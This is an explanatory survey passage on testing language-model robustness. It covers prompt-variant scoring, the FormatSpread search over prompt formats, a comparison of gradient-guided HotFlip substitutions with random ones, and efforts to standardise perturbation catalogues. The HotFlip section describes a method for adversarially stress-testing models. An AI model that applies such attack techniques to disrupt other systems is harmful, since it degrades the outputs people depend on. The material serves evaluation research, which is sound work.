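In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues tested models with both repeated runs and prompt variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers, four for each variant of a prompt, had to be right. The models and prompts were the same, so the difference comes entirely from the scoring.

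Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times, so they could separate consistent failures from occasional ones. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in every run, and the other half from prompts that it sometimes got right. With only one run per variant, they could have mistaken many of the occasional failures for sensitivity to wording.

Several models often had steady failures on the same variant. In families of prompts that at least three models failed, the hardest variant accounted for 61% of the failed runs on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures fell on a random variant. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A fixed list of difficult variants can therefore expose weaknesses in many models, though it will miss weaknesses specific to one model.

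The score also depends on how much reasoning the tester allows. GPT-6.2 Astra's all-correct score fell from 92.4% to 74.3% at a low reasoning setting. Less reasoning lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 97.5% to 55.1%, but barely affected its score on tasks that depended on reading an image.

The 86% score doesn't show whether these models are more or less reliable than people, because Kelly and colleagues gave people only one try at each original prompt and didn't test them on the variants. The human testers got 90.8% of the original prompts right, but someone with that chance of success on each of 16 independent tries would get all 16 right only 21% of the time.

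### Searching for the best and worst format

Brittlebench makes the same fifteen kinds of change to the prompts for every model, while a search can look for the prompts on which a particular model performs best and worst. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a search, called FormatSpread, which changes only a prompt's layout.

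A grammar, or set of rules for combining parts, defines the search space. The parts include the capitalisation of labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the separator after each label, the spacing between fields and the numbering of the options. The result is a list of formats that an ordinary user might plausibly choose. If A(pᵢ) is the model's accuracy with format pᵢ, then

spread = maxᵢ A(pᵢ) − minᵢ A(pᵢ).

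Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 queries. FormatSpread saves most of them with Thompson sampling, a method for dividing a limited number of tries among many options. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the possible accuracies,

Beta(α + correct answers so far, β + wrong answers so far),

where α and β express what the tester expected beforehand. In each round, the program draws one random value from every format's distribution and tests the format with the highest value on a small batch of new questions, for instance 20. A format with 18 correct answers out of 20 will usually beat one with 10 out of 20. A format with few tests has a wide distribution, so it sometimes draws a high value and gets another chance. Halfway through the budget, the program starts choosing the lowest value instead, to find the worst format.

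Thompson sampling estimated the spread to within one point of its true value using 51,200 queries, 16% of the full number. Dividing the same number of queries equally among the formats came within four points. Equal division gives each format only 160 questions. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 3.6 points, so the best and worst formats are hard to identify.

Models of that time had large spreads. Across 53 tasks, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2, and Llama-2-70B had a median of 17.1 and a maximum of 87.6. In one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. The program compared only the probabilities of the valid options, so unreadable answers can't explain that result.

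The best format for one model was often poor for another. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B beat the other by at least two points with one format, the other won by at least two points with a different format 14% of the time. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the range of accuracies over several formats. These models are now old, and their spreads don't show how current models respond to format changes such as a missing colon.

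A search over prompt formats can't rely on small changes to bring it steadily closer to its goal, as TextFooler can. Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in a row and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about 33% of cases, which is what we would expect if the three accuracies were in random order. A search that keeps the best format so far and adjusts it slightly would therefore gain little, whereas Thompson sampling doesn't need similar formats to have similar accuracies.

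The lowest accuracy in FormatSpread is also a less severe measure than the worst-case score used for attacks, because FormatSpread uses one format for all the questions, while an attack may choose a different perturbation for each. If ten formats each cause failures on a different 5% of the questions, the model scores 95% with every format and the spread is zero. But half of the questions fail in at least one format, so the worst-case score is 50%. The losses in Brittlebench are also less severe measures, since each is measured by applying one kind of change to a whole benchmark.

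### Guided and random words in the same places

FormatSpread uses only whether the model's answers are right or wrong, while HotFlip uses gradients to choose replacements. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues measured what the gradients add. They picked random positions in 300 Wikipedia passages and used a version of HotFlip to choose a new token (a word or word fragment) for each one. For comparison, they made a control text with random tokens in the positions that HotFlip had changed. RobTest had used the model's scores to choose where to make changes, but here the two texts differed only in how the replacements were chosen.

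The main measure was the negative log-likelihood,

NLL = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where T is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A higher value means that the model predicts the text less well. The second measure, output divergence, is the share of the model's continuation that would need editing to match its continuation of the clean text.

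| Model and share of tokens changed | NLL, random | NLL, HotFlip | Divergence, random | Divergence, HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5% | 4.81 | 5.38 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| GPT-2, 30% | 8.52 | 11.03 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 5% | 3.92 | 4.48 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 30% | 8.61 | 9.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

HotFlip did more damage than random replacement on both measures, in all six models tested and at both rates. But random replacement alone had much of the same effect. Measured from GPT-2's NLL of 3.92 on the clean passages, the increase from random replacement was about 61% of the increase from HotFlip at the 5% rate and about 65% at the 30% rate.

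Most of the remaining rise seems to come from testing candidate tokens on the model. HotFlip used the gradient to shortlist 50 tokens for each position, ran the model on each and kept the one that raised the NLL most. With a shortlist of one, GPT-2's NLL at the 30% rate was 8.91, not far above the 8.52 for random tokens. The comparison is rough because the attack rejects replacements that don't raise the NLL, so it may have made fewer changes with the shorter list.

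A high NLL does not necessarily indicate an error, because the measure appears to include the model's predictions of the inserted tokens, and a good language model should assign random words low probability. Output divergence is better evidence of a change in behavior, and HotFlip's advantage on that measure was smaller at the 30% rate. Neither kind of replacement had to preserve the meaning, so the experiment measures disruption rather than failures on valid texts. All six models were small, with the newest from the Qwen2.5 family of 2024.

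### Agreeing on what counts as a typo

Brittlebench and RobTest both report the effect of "typos", but Brittlebench's typo program selects about half the words, while RobTest's lightest malicious setting edits 5% of the characters. To prevent such mismatches, *perturber* gives each perturbation in its catalogue a name, a set of parameters and a seed (a number that fixes the random choices).

This works for changes that a simple program can make. In repeated tests, those perturbations gave identical output. Paraphrases are harder to standardise, because *perturber* has a language model write them and the wording can vary between calls. Groups that want to compare results on paraphrases would have to share the texts themselves. They would also have to apply combined changes in the same order, since capitalising words and then merging them gives a different text from merging them first.

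Papers can share definitions and still use different standards for whether a change preserves meaning. In *perturber*, Llama 3.3 70B checked whether the two texts had the same meaning, and 74% of the word-level changes passed. In Brittlebench, GPT-5 checked whether the altered question still had the same answer, and 99.8% of the riskiest word-level changes passed. The texts and edits also differed.

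The paper on *perturber* also shows why researchers should publish results for each question. On a set of school science questions, swapping easily confused words changed about fifty answers for each tested model, but average accuracy barely changed because new errors and new correct answers cancelled out. Random sampling doesn't explain these changes, since the program ranked the options by probability instead of having the model write an answer.

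Even published summaries can blur the definitions. The *perturber* paper quotes a maximum loss of 12% from Brittlebench, probably from an earlier version, while the October 2026 version reports about 21%. It also describes the 63% as how often two models swap ranks, but the figure is how often the ranking of six models changes at all. Broader terms are even less precise. In the 2026 thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, "input sequence variations" are deliberate attacks such as hidden instructions, so the thesis's success rates are not comparable with losses from typos or extra spaces.
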